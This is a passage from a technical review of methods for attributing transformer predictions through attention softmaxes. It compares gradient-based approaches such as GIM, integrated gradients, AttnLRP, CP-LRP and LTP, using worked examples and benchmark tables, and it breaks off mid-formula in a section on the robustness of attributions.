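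When the assumption is wrong, GIM can give the gradient on a score the wrong sign. Suppose a head has scores (4, 2, 0) and values (0, 1, −4), so its output is 0.054. The ordinary gradient on the first score is −0.047, which has the right sign because setting that score to zero would raise the output to 0.361. At a temperature of 2, the third token's negative value gets more weight and the gradient becomes 0.077. A user would conclude that the first score supports the output, although setting it alone to zero raises the output.

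However, setting the first two scores to zero together lowers the output by 1.054. GIM's gradients estimate this drop at 0.85, while ordinary gradients estimate it at 0.04. GIM's estimate is therefore far more accurate for the pair, even though its estimate for the first score alone is wrong.

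## Fourth position: keep the sum by integrating along a path

GIM only approximates the effect of all of a head's attention scores going to zero together. Integrated gradients gives this effect exactly and doesn't require choosing a temperature. It uses the gradients at every point on a path from a baseline to the observed scores, rather than a single tangent at those scores. The scores' attributions always add up to the change in output from the baseline, but each score's share depends on the baseline and the path.

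### Why the shares add up

Let $x$ be the input and $x'$ the baseline. Integrated gradients moves along the straight line between them, averages the derivative for each input over the line, and multiplies it by the distance that input travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

To prove completeness, write the output along the line as a function of $t$ alone, $F(t) = f(x' + t(x-x'))$. By the chain rule, its slope is

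$$F'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big).$$

The sum of all the shares is therefore the integral of $F'$ from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals $F(1) - F(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. The argument requires $f$ to be smooth along the line, and the softmax is smooth everywhere.

Along the straight line from a baseline of zeros to (2, 3), the derivative of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. So $x_1$ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3, and $x_2$ also gets 3, for the correct total of 6. Gradient times input gave 6 to each. Integration also fixes the opposite failure, which occurs when a function rises to 1 and then stays flat, because the line passes through the part where the function rises.

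### Applying it to attention scores

At a softmax, take scores of zero as the baseline. Every weight is then $1/N$. The share of score $i$ in weight $j$ is its score times an average derivative:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i}(s_j) = x_i \int_0^1 s_j(tx)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - s_i(tx)\big)\,dt.$$

The bracket contains 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The integral never divides by a score or by a difference between scores. A softmax derivative is at most one quarter in magnitude, so each share is at most a quarter of its score in magnitude. A score of zero gets a share of zero, so the explosion that follows equal sharing of the bias does not occur in the layer below.

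The table gives the shares for scores (2, 1, 0), up to rounding.

| Weight | Share of first score | Second score | Third score | Sum of shares | Default $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665 | 0.481 | −0.149 | 0 | 0.332 | 0.333 |
| 0.245 | −0.298 | 0.210 | 0 | −0.089 | 0.333 |
| 0.090 | −0.183 | −0.061 | 0 | −0.243 | 0.333 |

In each row, the shares and the default add up to the weight. For the first weight, integration moves the tangent's curvature error of 0.049 from the bias into the shares, so the bias contains only the default, which belongs to the baseline. The signs are also right. For example, the first score lowers the third weight, and its share in that weight is negative.

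The gain is much larger when the softmax is saturated. At (10, 1, 0), the tangent accounts for 0.0016 of the first weight. Integration assigns 0.705 to the first score and −0.038 to the second, because the early part of the line crosses the region where the weight is still rising. In the long text where one token has a score of 6.91 and 1,000 others have zero, that token's weight is 0.5; the tangent assigns it 1.727 and integration assigns it 0.499.

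Integration also handles redundant tokens, at least for joint effects. In the passage that names a city twice, with scores (3, 3, 0), it attributes a total of 0.309 to the two relevant scores. This is exactly their joint effect, because the baseline sets both scores to zero. Edin and colleagues approximate the same effect with a higher temperature. Like GIM, integration can misstate an individual effect. In the head with scores (4, 2, 0) and values (0, 1, −4), it attributes 0.423 to the first score, although setting that score alone to zero would raise the output.

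### What the baseline and the path decide

All baselines whose scores are all equal produce the same weights, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one of them, even though they produce different shares. With a baseline of (−1, −1, −1) instead of zeros, each of the scores (2, 1, 0) moves one unit further, and the shares of the first weight become 0.722, −0.298 and −0.091. The total is still 0.332. Adding a constant to all the scores creates the same ambiguity in the tangent rule.

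The choice of path matters even more when the values are included. The head with scores (2, 1, 0) and values (1, 4, −2) outputs 1.464. At a baseline where all scores and values are zero, it outputs zero. Different paths lead from this baseline to the actual scores and values.

| Path | Total credit to the values | Total credit to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Move the scores, then the values | 1.464 | 0 |
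| Move the values, then the scores | 1.000 | 0.464 |
| Move both together in a straight line | 1.318 | 0.146 |

The attributions in each of the three rows sum to the output. In the top row, the scores change while the values are still zero, so the output stays at zero and the scores receive zero attribution. The values then increase under the final attention weights, which gives the same attributions as holding those weights fixed. The rule of Ali and colleagues is therefore also a path integral, along a path that changes the scores before the values.

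In the middle row, the values grow first, while attention is equal, so their attribution is their plain average of 1. Changing the scores then adds 0.464. This order is useful for measuring what the head gained by attending selectively. The straight line is a reasonable convention because it treats scores and values alike, but other paths also keep the sum.

### Using the integral to find circuits

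*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) applies the integral to a single attention weight. Its method, ACC++, looks for the earlier components responsible for a head attending from one token to another.

ACC++ splits the output of each earlier component into directions that the head can read, which it obtains from a singular value decomposition of the head's combined query and key matrix. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Candidate $i$ adds some amount $c_{ik}$ to the score of every token $k$, and these amounts sum exactly to the scores. The candidate's attribution for the attention weight on token $j$ is

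$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 s_j(t)\Big(c_{ij} - \sum_k c_{ik}\,s_k(t)\Big)dt,$$

where $s(t)$ is the softmax of the scores multiplied by $t$. Franco and colleagues evaluate it with 64 steps of the trapezoidal rule.

The bracket is the difference between what a candidate adds to the chosen token's score and the average it adds across all tokens, weighted by current attention. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score therefore gets zero. This removes the ambiguity about constants for whole candidates, but not for individual scores. The integral takes little compute because each step recomputes one row of attention weights from stored scores, so ACC++ needs only one forward pass of the model.

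The search then removes the candidate with the highest attribution, recomputes the true attention weight, and continues until the weight falls below a threshold (2.5 times the default $1/N$ in the main experiments). ACC++ repeats the search for the components it has found, working backward to build a circuit for one prompt.

An earlier version of the method, ACC, used a linear substitute for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. ACC++ produces far smaller circuits. On the task with sentences about Anna and Tom, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small, while the circuits' overlap with published reference circuits stayed about the same. But Franco and colleagues changed both the candidates and the treatment of the softmax, so these numbers do not isolate the benefit of integration. The search also uses only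 the order of the attributions and checks each removal against the real softmax, so it would work equally well with scores that were correctly ordered but had the wrong sum.

Franco and colleagues used the smaller circuits to compare how models solve different versions of the same task. The correct name can come first, as in the sentence about Anna and Tom, or second, if the sentence opens with "After Tom and Anna". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two groups according to this order. One head in a late layer picks out the correct name in both versions, but very different signals direct it. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the surface wording.

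They also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits for the four languages share many components but often use different signals, and the Spanish and Portuguese circuits are especially similar. The distance between circuits correlates with the syntactic distance between languages at 0.83, though this is based on only six language pairs.

Removing or strengthening the signals changed the model's performance on the names task much more than doing the same to random signals, which gives the signals some support. The verbal descriptions are weaker evidence because a language model both writes and judges them. In a statistical test against random contexts, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a usable description, compared with only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to emit a signal, so its account of a prompt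 can stop partway.

### The softmax at the output

The final softmax is harder to handle with gradients. If a model chooses among three tokens with logits (10, 5, 2), the first token has a probability of 0.993. Gradient times input assigns the three logits relevances of 0.070, −0.033 and −0.001. These sum to 0.036, which leaves 96% of the probability assigned to the bias. Less relevance reaches the network as the prediction becomes more confident.

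The final softmax also has no value path around it. Jantsch and colleagues add that any error there affects everything below, since the explanation of the network starts from the softmax. They stop at the logits for these reasons.

Achtibat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, explaining the output at a higher temperature $T$, which divides the logits by $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 5$, the logits in the example become (2, 1, 0.4) and the first token's probability falls to 0.637. The contributions grow in magnitude to 0.462, −0.149 and −0.033, for a total of 0.280. More relevance passes through the softmax, but it explains a probability of 0.637 that the model did not assign. At the normal temperature, a small increase in the second logit lowers the first token's probability about 20 times as much as the same increase in the third logit, but at $T = 5$ the ratio is only 1.8. A high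 temperature thus gives unlikely tokens a larger part in the explanation.

Integration avoids the saturation without changing the probability. Along a path from equal logits to (10, 5, 2), the shares total 0.660, the full increase over the default probability of one third. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the default is less than 0.00001, so the shares would account for nearly all of the probability.

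### Splitting a probability across layers

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a path integral to find the layers in which a predicted token gains its probability. The method builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation, output matrix and softmax to an intermediate layer's hidden state, as if the network ended there. This gives a probability for the token at every layer.

IG-Lens integrates along a path that starts at a baseline, which is an average hidden state over the sequence, and passes through the hidden states of selected layers to the final one. It credits the integral over each segment to the layer where the segment ends. By the same theorem as before, this integral equals the difference between the probabilities at the segment's two ends. If $p_0$ is the probability at the baseline and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the probabilities at the selected layers, the shares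 are $p_1 - p_0$, $p_2 - p_1$ and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the shares sum to $p_K - p_0$.

This makes the sum exact, but it also makes the integration unnecessary. Nguyen's default calculation uses no gradients. It evaluates the probability at points along each segment and adds up the changes. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the logit lens at one layer minus the logit lens at the previous one. Any ordering of the hidden states that starts at the baseline and ends at the final state would also give an exact sum. IG-Lens therefore divides a total among successive states, for which subtraction is enough, but does not solve the problem of dividing a softmax output among its inputs.

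Nguyen checked the arithmetic on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and got the same total with four steps per segment as with 64. The paper's one example is the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "capital", nearly all the probability is present by layer 12, with a share of 0.959. The last part of "Hanoi" gets most of its probability, 0.59, at layer 16. A share is negative when a layer temporarily reduces the probability, as layer 14 does for "capital", with a share of −0.081.

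The shares depend on which layers one selects, because each selected layer also collects the changes from the skipped layers below it. They also omit whatever a layer contributes through later attention heads and MLPs. For example, a layer might prepare information that becomes readable only five layers later, and the method would credit the later layer. Nguyen acknowledges that keeping the sum exact brings these limitations and recommends other methods for measuring a layer's total effect.

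Whether the shares identify layers that matter is still an open question. Nguyen proposes to test this by disabling the layer where IG-Lens places a token's appearance and checking whether the probability falls more than when other layers are disabled. The paper reports no results for this test.

### Integrating through the whole network

Integrated gradients usually scores the words of a prompt by treating the model as a single function from embeddings to a logit. Completeness then holds for the network as a whole, and no layer needs a special rule. But every point on the path requires a forward and backward pass. With 20 steps, the number Achtibat and colleagues used, an explanation takes about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

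A finite number of steps also makes the sum approximate. Their formula samples the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points, starting one step after the baseline. For the saturated softmax with scores (10, 1, 0), the total is 0.612 instead of 0.666, because the gradient is largest near the start of the line, which this formula samples poorly. The trapezoidal rule with 64 steps misses the total by about 0.0001. A full network has many such softmaxes, and they can change at different points along the path.

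Normalisation layers make the problem worse for a baseline of zero embeddings. Moving along the straight path only scales the embeddings, and the normalisation in a Llama model largely removes scale. The attention scores in the first layer therefore come close to their final values early on the path. With evenly spaced steps, most of the computation then happens where these scores hardly change.

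In deep networks, gradients can also change erratically between nearby inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Averaging along a path should smooth this out, which was part of the motivation for using integrated gradients, but Achtibat and colleagues conclude that it does not work well enough in large transformers. In the table of their results, the score for Llama 2 is the area between the two removal curves, and the score for the question-answering models is the proportion of cases in which the highest-scoring token lies in the correct answer.

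| Model and data | Random | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | −0.01 | 0.12 | 1.23 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | −0.07 | 0.18 | 4.05 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2.0 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2.0 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Integration clearly improves on the plain gradient in three of the four rows, but it is far behind AttnLRP, which loses part of the sum at every attention head. On Flan-T5-XL, integration is much worse than the plain gradient, scoring 0.10 against 0.60. That row measures agreement with the human-marked answer rather than faithfulness, since the model may have relied on other words too, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

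The totals that Jantsch and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow a similar pattern, in which integrated gradients falls between gradient times input and LTP. Disruption and recovery show where integrated gradients falls short.

| Measure | Random | Integrated gradients | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1000, disruption (lower is better) | 14.22 | 9.92 | 5.79 |
| Known 1000, recovery (higher is better) | 22.78 | 24.49 | 33.88 |
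| SQuAD v2.0, disruption | 50.64 | 17.92 | 17.73 |
| SQuAD v2.0, recovery | 52.39 | 79.53 | 92.51 |
| IMDb, disruption | 84.44 | 81.29 | 69.34 |
| IMDb, recovery | 85.93 | 92.41 | 99.51 |

On SQuAD, integrated gradients is almost as good as LTP at finding words whose removal damages the prediction, but worse at finding a set of words that is sufficient on its own. On the short factual prompts of Known 1000, its recovery is barely better than chance.

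A complete method can rank tokens this poorly because completeness is a single equation. For a prompt of 500 tokens, it fixes the sum of the 500 scores but not their order. If noise adds 5 to one token's score and subtracts 5 from another's, the total does not change, but an important word may drop below an irrelevant one. Using more steps corrects the total but may not correct the ranking, because even the exact integral includes gradients at inputs unlike any text the model has processed, such as embeddings halfway between zeros and the sentence. These gradients count towards the scores but reveal little about how the model handles the actual sentence.

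Starting the path from a real prompt instead of from zeros may help. In circuit searches, where the path runs between two real prompts, adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching raised the circuit performance ratio. The points in between are still artificial, but both endpoints are real text, and the experimenter chose the difference being explained.

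## Does propagating through softmax make attributions more accurate?

AttnLRP sends half of an attention head's relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, while CP-LRP gives all of it to the values. AttnLRP should be better at finding the words and components that matter if the softmax path carries real information about the model, but CP-LRP should be better if that path mostly carries approximation error. Some published experiments favor AttnLRP and others favor CP-LRP, partly because they use different models and measures, and partly because many change several rules at once.

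### The original comparison

When Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, they compared it with CP-LRP and found that fixing the attention weights makes explanations less faithful. They measured faithfulness by the area between removal curves for Llama 2 and the image classifier ViT-B-16, and by the rate of hitting the correct answer for the other two models.

| Model and data | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
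|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2.0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2.0 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scores higher in every row, and its leads on Llama 2 are many times the reported margins of error. But on question answering, its lead ranges from 3 percentage points with Flan-T5-XL to 46 with Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues explain this largely by parts of Mixtral outside the attention heads. A router in Mixtral passes each token to a few of several parallel MLPs, called experts, and weights their outputs with another softmax. The experts also contain gated products. Achtibat and colleagues describe Flan-T5-XL, on which the two methods score nearly the same, as using only standard attention layers.

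For the image classifier, both scores in the table come from versions that give extra weight to positive contributions. Without that adjustment, CP-LRP scored 2.53. The adjustment therefore added 3.53 to its score, far more than the 0.13 gained by switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP.

### Sentences with a known relevant word

In "The secretaries near the cars have", the verb is plural because "secretaries" is plural, so a good explanation of the verb should identify that word. Arras and colleagues built a test from about 29,000 such natural sentences, using a grammar parser to find each verb's subject. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and kept only the cases the model got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Their "LRP" holds attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

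| Model | Fixed weights | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is better on BERT and Llama, and fixed weights are better on GPT-2. The share of positive relevance on the subject follows the same pattern, rising from 0.221 with fixed weights to 0.387 with AttnLRP in Llama-3.2-1B but falling from 0.407 to 0.351 in GPT-2 XL. Two of AttnLRP's developers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, also worked on this comparison, so the GPT-2 result goes against their own method.

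The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights fixed but does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. It found the subject in 86.7% of cases on GPT-2 Small and 88.5% on GPT-2 XL, but only 69.0% and 61.4% on the two Llama models.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why results differ between model families whose components are mostly similar. Llama's larger gap may come partly from its gated MLPs. AttnLRP has its own rule for products in general, so switching methods on Llama probably changes attribution through the MLPs as well as the attention heads. BERT and GPT-2 have opposite results even though neither has gated MLPs.

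This test measures agreement with grammar, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness because a model could infer a plural verb from a word such as "these" instead of from the subject. On BERT-base, gradient magnitude alone found the subject exactly as often as AttnLRP did, so the test hardly separates good methods from simple ones on that model.

### Removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, published in October 2025, favours CP-LRP. The researchers used BERT-base classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST's short sentences and IMDb's longer texts. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also measured the usual gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

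| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice AttnLRP's. On IMDb the two are almost equal, and the researchers suggest this may be because longer texts have more correlated features. They write in their introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in removal tests, but their results show this only for SST, while on IMDb CP-LRP has the larger gap.

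The bottom row makes it harder to treat leave-one-out as the truth. The leave-one-out ranking does worse than both LRP variants in the removal test, and on IMDb its gap is only about half of theirs. Leave-one-out undervalues redundant words, and a long review may praise a film in several places. The IMDb removal test also removes blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scores tokens singly, which may add to the difference.

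The researchers rescaled each set of scores to sum to one before correlating them. This doesn't change the correlation when the total is positive, but dividing by a negative total reverses its sign. The effects of single removals can have a negative total, so this step may add noise.

### The two proposed errors

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proposes two reasons why propagating through the softmax could mislead. One is the default that the softmax returns when all attention scores are equal. The researchers argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, while leave-one-out would find almost no effect if all the inputs are close to zero. This is a fair objection to rules that share the bias equally, but it does not apply to AttnLRP, whose rule multiplies by the attention score and so gives almost nothing to a score near zero.

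The other is linearisation error. When the scores are large but similar, attention is flat, and the researchers argue that the derivatives then reveal little about the effect of removing an input. The error is real, but the derivatives can also overstate the effect. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5 and values of 3, 0 and 0, so the output is 1. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by 0.99, while gradient times input attributes 3.33 to that score.

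It is possible to calculate exactly what masking does within one head. If token $i$ has attention weight $s_i$ and value $v_i$, and the head's output is $o$, masking the token redistributes its weight over the others and lowers the output by

$$o - o_{\setminus i} = \frac{s_i}{1-s_i}\,(v_i - o).$$

The difference $v_i - o$ also appears in the softmax derivative, but not in the fixed-weight share, $s_i v_i$. In principle, then, the softmax path contains information that affects leave-one-out results but is missing from fixed-weight attributions.

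The table shows this for the earlier head with scores (2, 1, 0) and values (1, 4, −2). For AttnLRP, each token's total combines its value's share with its key's share.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Correlation with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of masking | −0.92 | 0.82 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| Fixed weights | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.44 |
| AttnLRP | 0.18 | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.76 |
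| AttnLRP, all scores lowered by 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

With the original scores, AttnLRP agrees with masking better than fixed weights do. Subtracting 2 from every score changes neither the attention weights nor the effect of masking, but it makes AttnLRP agree with masking less well than fixed weights do. Because AttnLRP depends on such a constant, it can give a poor attribution even when the derivative is useful. Nobody has tested whether this happens in BERT, but it would fit the SST result.

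### Which layers make the difference

The researchers switched BERT's 12 layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to fixed attention weights, first one at a time and then in growing groups from either end, to find where the disagreement arose. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Layers with fixed weights | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, removal gap |
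|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, fixing the weights in the upper six layers gives a higher correlation than fixing them in every layer. Fixing them in the tenth layer alone raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. The researchers conclude that softmax propagation is most harmful in the middle and late layers, several of which have flatter attention, and that AttnLRP's rules may be more useful in the early layers.

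The IMDb results fit this less well. Fixing the weights in the last two layers lowers the correlation to 0.20 but improves the removal gap. The removal gap on SST is also erratic. Fixing the first layer alone raises the gap from 0.83 to 0.87, but fixing it when the other eleven are already fixed lowers the gap from 0.98 to 0.79. AttnLRP's 0.04 advantage over CP-LRP on this measure is therefore weak evidence.

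### The same function with different scores

Switching to CP-LRP also removes AttnLRP's equal split at products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* criticises this split separately because it lacks implementation invariance: its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function.

The proof uses the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute the function as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2x_3)$.

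- In the order $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which divides its share into 6 and 6. The scores are 6, 6 and 12.
- In the order $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the same rule gives 12, 6 and 6.

Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number in both cases.

The researchers then looked for the effect in trained networks. Without the softmax, attention is a product of queries, keys and values, and the order of multiplication no longer affects the output. They trained such a model to 85% accuracy on small images of handwritten digits and computed the product in both orders with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients necessarily gave identical scores for both, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not make scores accurate.

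AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. This model has no softmax, so softmax propagation cannot have caused these low correlations. In BERT too, some of the disagreement may therefore come from how AttnLRP treats products.

In the three-number example, treating the whole product as one operation and dividing its gradient by three removes the ambiguity, because each number then gets 8 whatever the order. The researchers suggest similarly applying one rule to a larger block of the attention mechanism in transformers, but they did not develop the idea. Standard attention also has a softmax between its two products, which rules out this particular reordering. The proof shows that the rule can give inconsistent scores, but it does not establish how much this affects an ordinary transformer.

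### Shifting weight within one model

LTP's path weights allow a more direct comparison, because adjusting them moves relevance between the values and the softmax path without changing the method. Jantsch and colleagues varied the total weight on the content pathways in their main sensitivity test, which used the factual completions of Known 1000. Token attributions were best with 50 to 70% of the weight on content, but attributions to heads and neurons were best at about 20%.

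The second figure is weaker support for propagating through the softmax than it seems, because the remaining 80%, the control share, includes the MLP gates as well as the queries and keys. An appendix separates them, using IMDb for tokens and the sentences about Anna and Tom for components. On the Anna and Tom sentences, Jantsch and colleagues got the best result with 10% on content when they varied only the MLP weights, and with 50% when they varied only the attention weights. The preference for control pathways in components thus comes from the gates.

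The attention-only sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closest to directly testing the first two positions. A value weight of 1 holds the attention weights fixed, and 0.5 gives AttnLRP's treatment of attention. The MLP rules stay the same. The figures are total faithfulness scores.

| Weight on the values | IMDb, tokens | Names task, components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78 | 54.07 |
| 0.2 | 26.74 | 60.52 |
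| 0.5 | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 1 | 28.37 | 29.14 |

Sending half of the relevance through the softmax clearly beats fixed weights on both tasks and triples the score for components. Sending all of it through is worse than sending half. On IMDb, a value weight of 0.6 (38.31) does as well as an even split, so the exact proportion hardly matters near the middle.

Lowering the value weight also weakens the attention heads' value paths relative to the residual stream, which could change the ranking by itself. In another sweep, which helps address this, Jantsch and colleagues fixed the value weight at 0.5 and varied how the other half was split between queries and keys. On the names task, the score was 91.82 with all of it on the keys, 101.98 with a fifth of it on the queries, and 49.87 with all of it on the queries. The relevance that passes through the softmax therefore affects which components rank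 highest. The effect was much smaller for tokens on IMDb, where scores ranged from 35.74 to 40.10.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP's default scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 of these sentences. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. For heads with a noticeable causal effect, the signs always agreed. Scores computed partly through the softmax can therefore match real interventions well, but the comparison did not include a version with fixed weights.

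### Why the results disagree

None of the comparisons between fixed weights and AttnLRP's treatment changes the softmax rule alone. Fixing the weights stops relevance from passing through the softmax, but it also doubles the relevance that the values receive. Those appear to be the only changes on BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier, and in LTP's attention-only sweep. On Mixtral, and probably on the Llama models, switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP also changes how relevance passes through gated MLPs. A cleaner test would give the values half of the relevance in both conditions, and either send the other half through the softmax or discard it. Edin and colleagues did isolate the softmax derivative when they removed GIM's higher temperature, and the effects were small and mixed. However, both of their conditions used the softmax path, so they did not test the effect of leaving it out.

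The difference between encoders, which read a text in both directions, and decoders, which read only from left to right, does not explain the pattern. BERT is an encoder, and AttnLRP does better on it in the grammar test but worse in the leave-one-out test on SST. GPT-2 and Llama are both decoders, but the method that does better in the grammar test differs between them. The task may matter more. Finding a verb's subject depends on attending to the right word, whereas a classifier can often judge a short review by adding up the sentiment of its words, and the values may be enough for that. But fixed weights work better for GPT-2 in the grammar test, so the task cannot be the whole explanation.

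Leave-one-out and cumulative removal also measure different things. Leave-one-out removes one token and keeps the rest of the text in place, and the correlation depends on the size of every score. Cumulative removal takes out sets of tokens and uses only the order of their scores. CP-LRP can therefore match leave-one-out much better on SST without doing better in the removal test. The SST correlations are the relevant evidence for what would happen if a single word were missing. The removal curves, which favour AttnLRP on Llama 2 and are mixed on BERT, are more useful for finding a set of words that together support a prediction.

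Fixing the attention weights can hide more of an internal component's influence than a token's. An input word usually affects the output through its values somewhere in the network, so CP-LRP can often find it even if it misses the word's influence on attention. An internal component may do little except influence where a later head attends. Franco and colleagues traced signals of this kind in the names task, and fixing the weights gives no credit to a component that acts only through such signals. This may be why propagating through softmax helps far more on the names task than with tokens on IMDb.

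## Do stable propagation rules give explanations that resist small input changes?

AttnLRP uses bounded factors at a softmax, so no single softmax step can amplify the relevance without limit. But the factors depend on the input, so a small edit that changes them also changes the explanation. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from image classifiers.

### Measuring robustness

An explanation is robust if its scores change little per unit of change in the input. If $e(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, a common measure is the largest such ratio within a small radius $r$:

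$$L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|e(x')-e(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

The earlier function returns the larger of two inputs. When its input changes from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the gradient times input explanation changes 100 times as much as the input does.

Max-sensitivity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is the largest change in the scores within the radius, without the division. For text, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) divides by a distance between the two texts, because ignoring the size of the edit makes results hard to compare.

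If a small edit sharply changes the model's behaviour, a correct explanation should change sharply too. *There is More to Attention* (2025) objects that the ratio above penalises such explanations. To account for the model's own sensitivity, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) also compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representations or logits.

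### Why bounded factors are not enough

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the fact that the softmax's outputs never change by more than half as much as its inputs. However, those inputs are attention scores, and the model may amplify a small edit to its own input before the edit reaches the softmax.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, both with a value of 1, and the difference between their scores is 50 times some input feature $u$. The attention weights are (0.5, 0.5) at $u = 0$ and (0.993, 0.007) at $u = 0.1$, but the output is 1 in both cases. A method that holds the attention weights fixed gives each token a share equal to its weight. AttnLRP gives half that amount, as it does whenever the values are equal. Under both methods, the attribution shifts almost entirely to the first token, even though the output is unchanged and all the factors are small.

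Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the explanation is compared with the output or with the head's attention weights. It is extremely unstable relative to the output, but it has changed exactly as much as it should relative to the weights, because the head switched from attending to two tokens to attending to one.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that methods that remove inputs are robust if the model's output changes at a limited rate, whereas gradient methods need the *gradient* to change at a limited rate. Bounded first derivatives do not guarantee this. In the example, the derivative of the first weight with respect to $u$ falls from 12.5 to 0.33 between the two inputs.

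### Flat weights and steady gradients

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) make explanations more robust through ordinary training by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. A gradient explanation is stable where the model has low curvature with respect to its inputs, because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Penalising this curvature directly has a similar effect but makes training about four times slower.

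Their argument links two kinds of curvature. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot settle in a sharply curved valley of the loss if its steps are large, because it keeps overshooting. An earlier result bounds the curvature in the weights by $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second link is that a network's first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a network that reacts weakly to changes in its weights tends to react weakly to changes in its inputs. Together these give

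$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)] \;\lesssim\; \frac{2}{\eta\,c},$$

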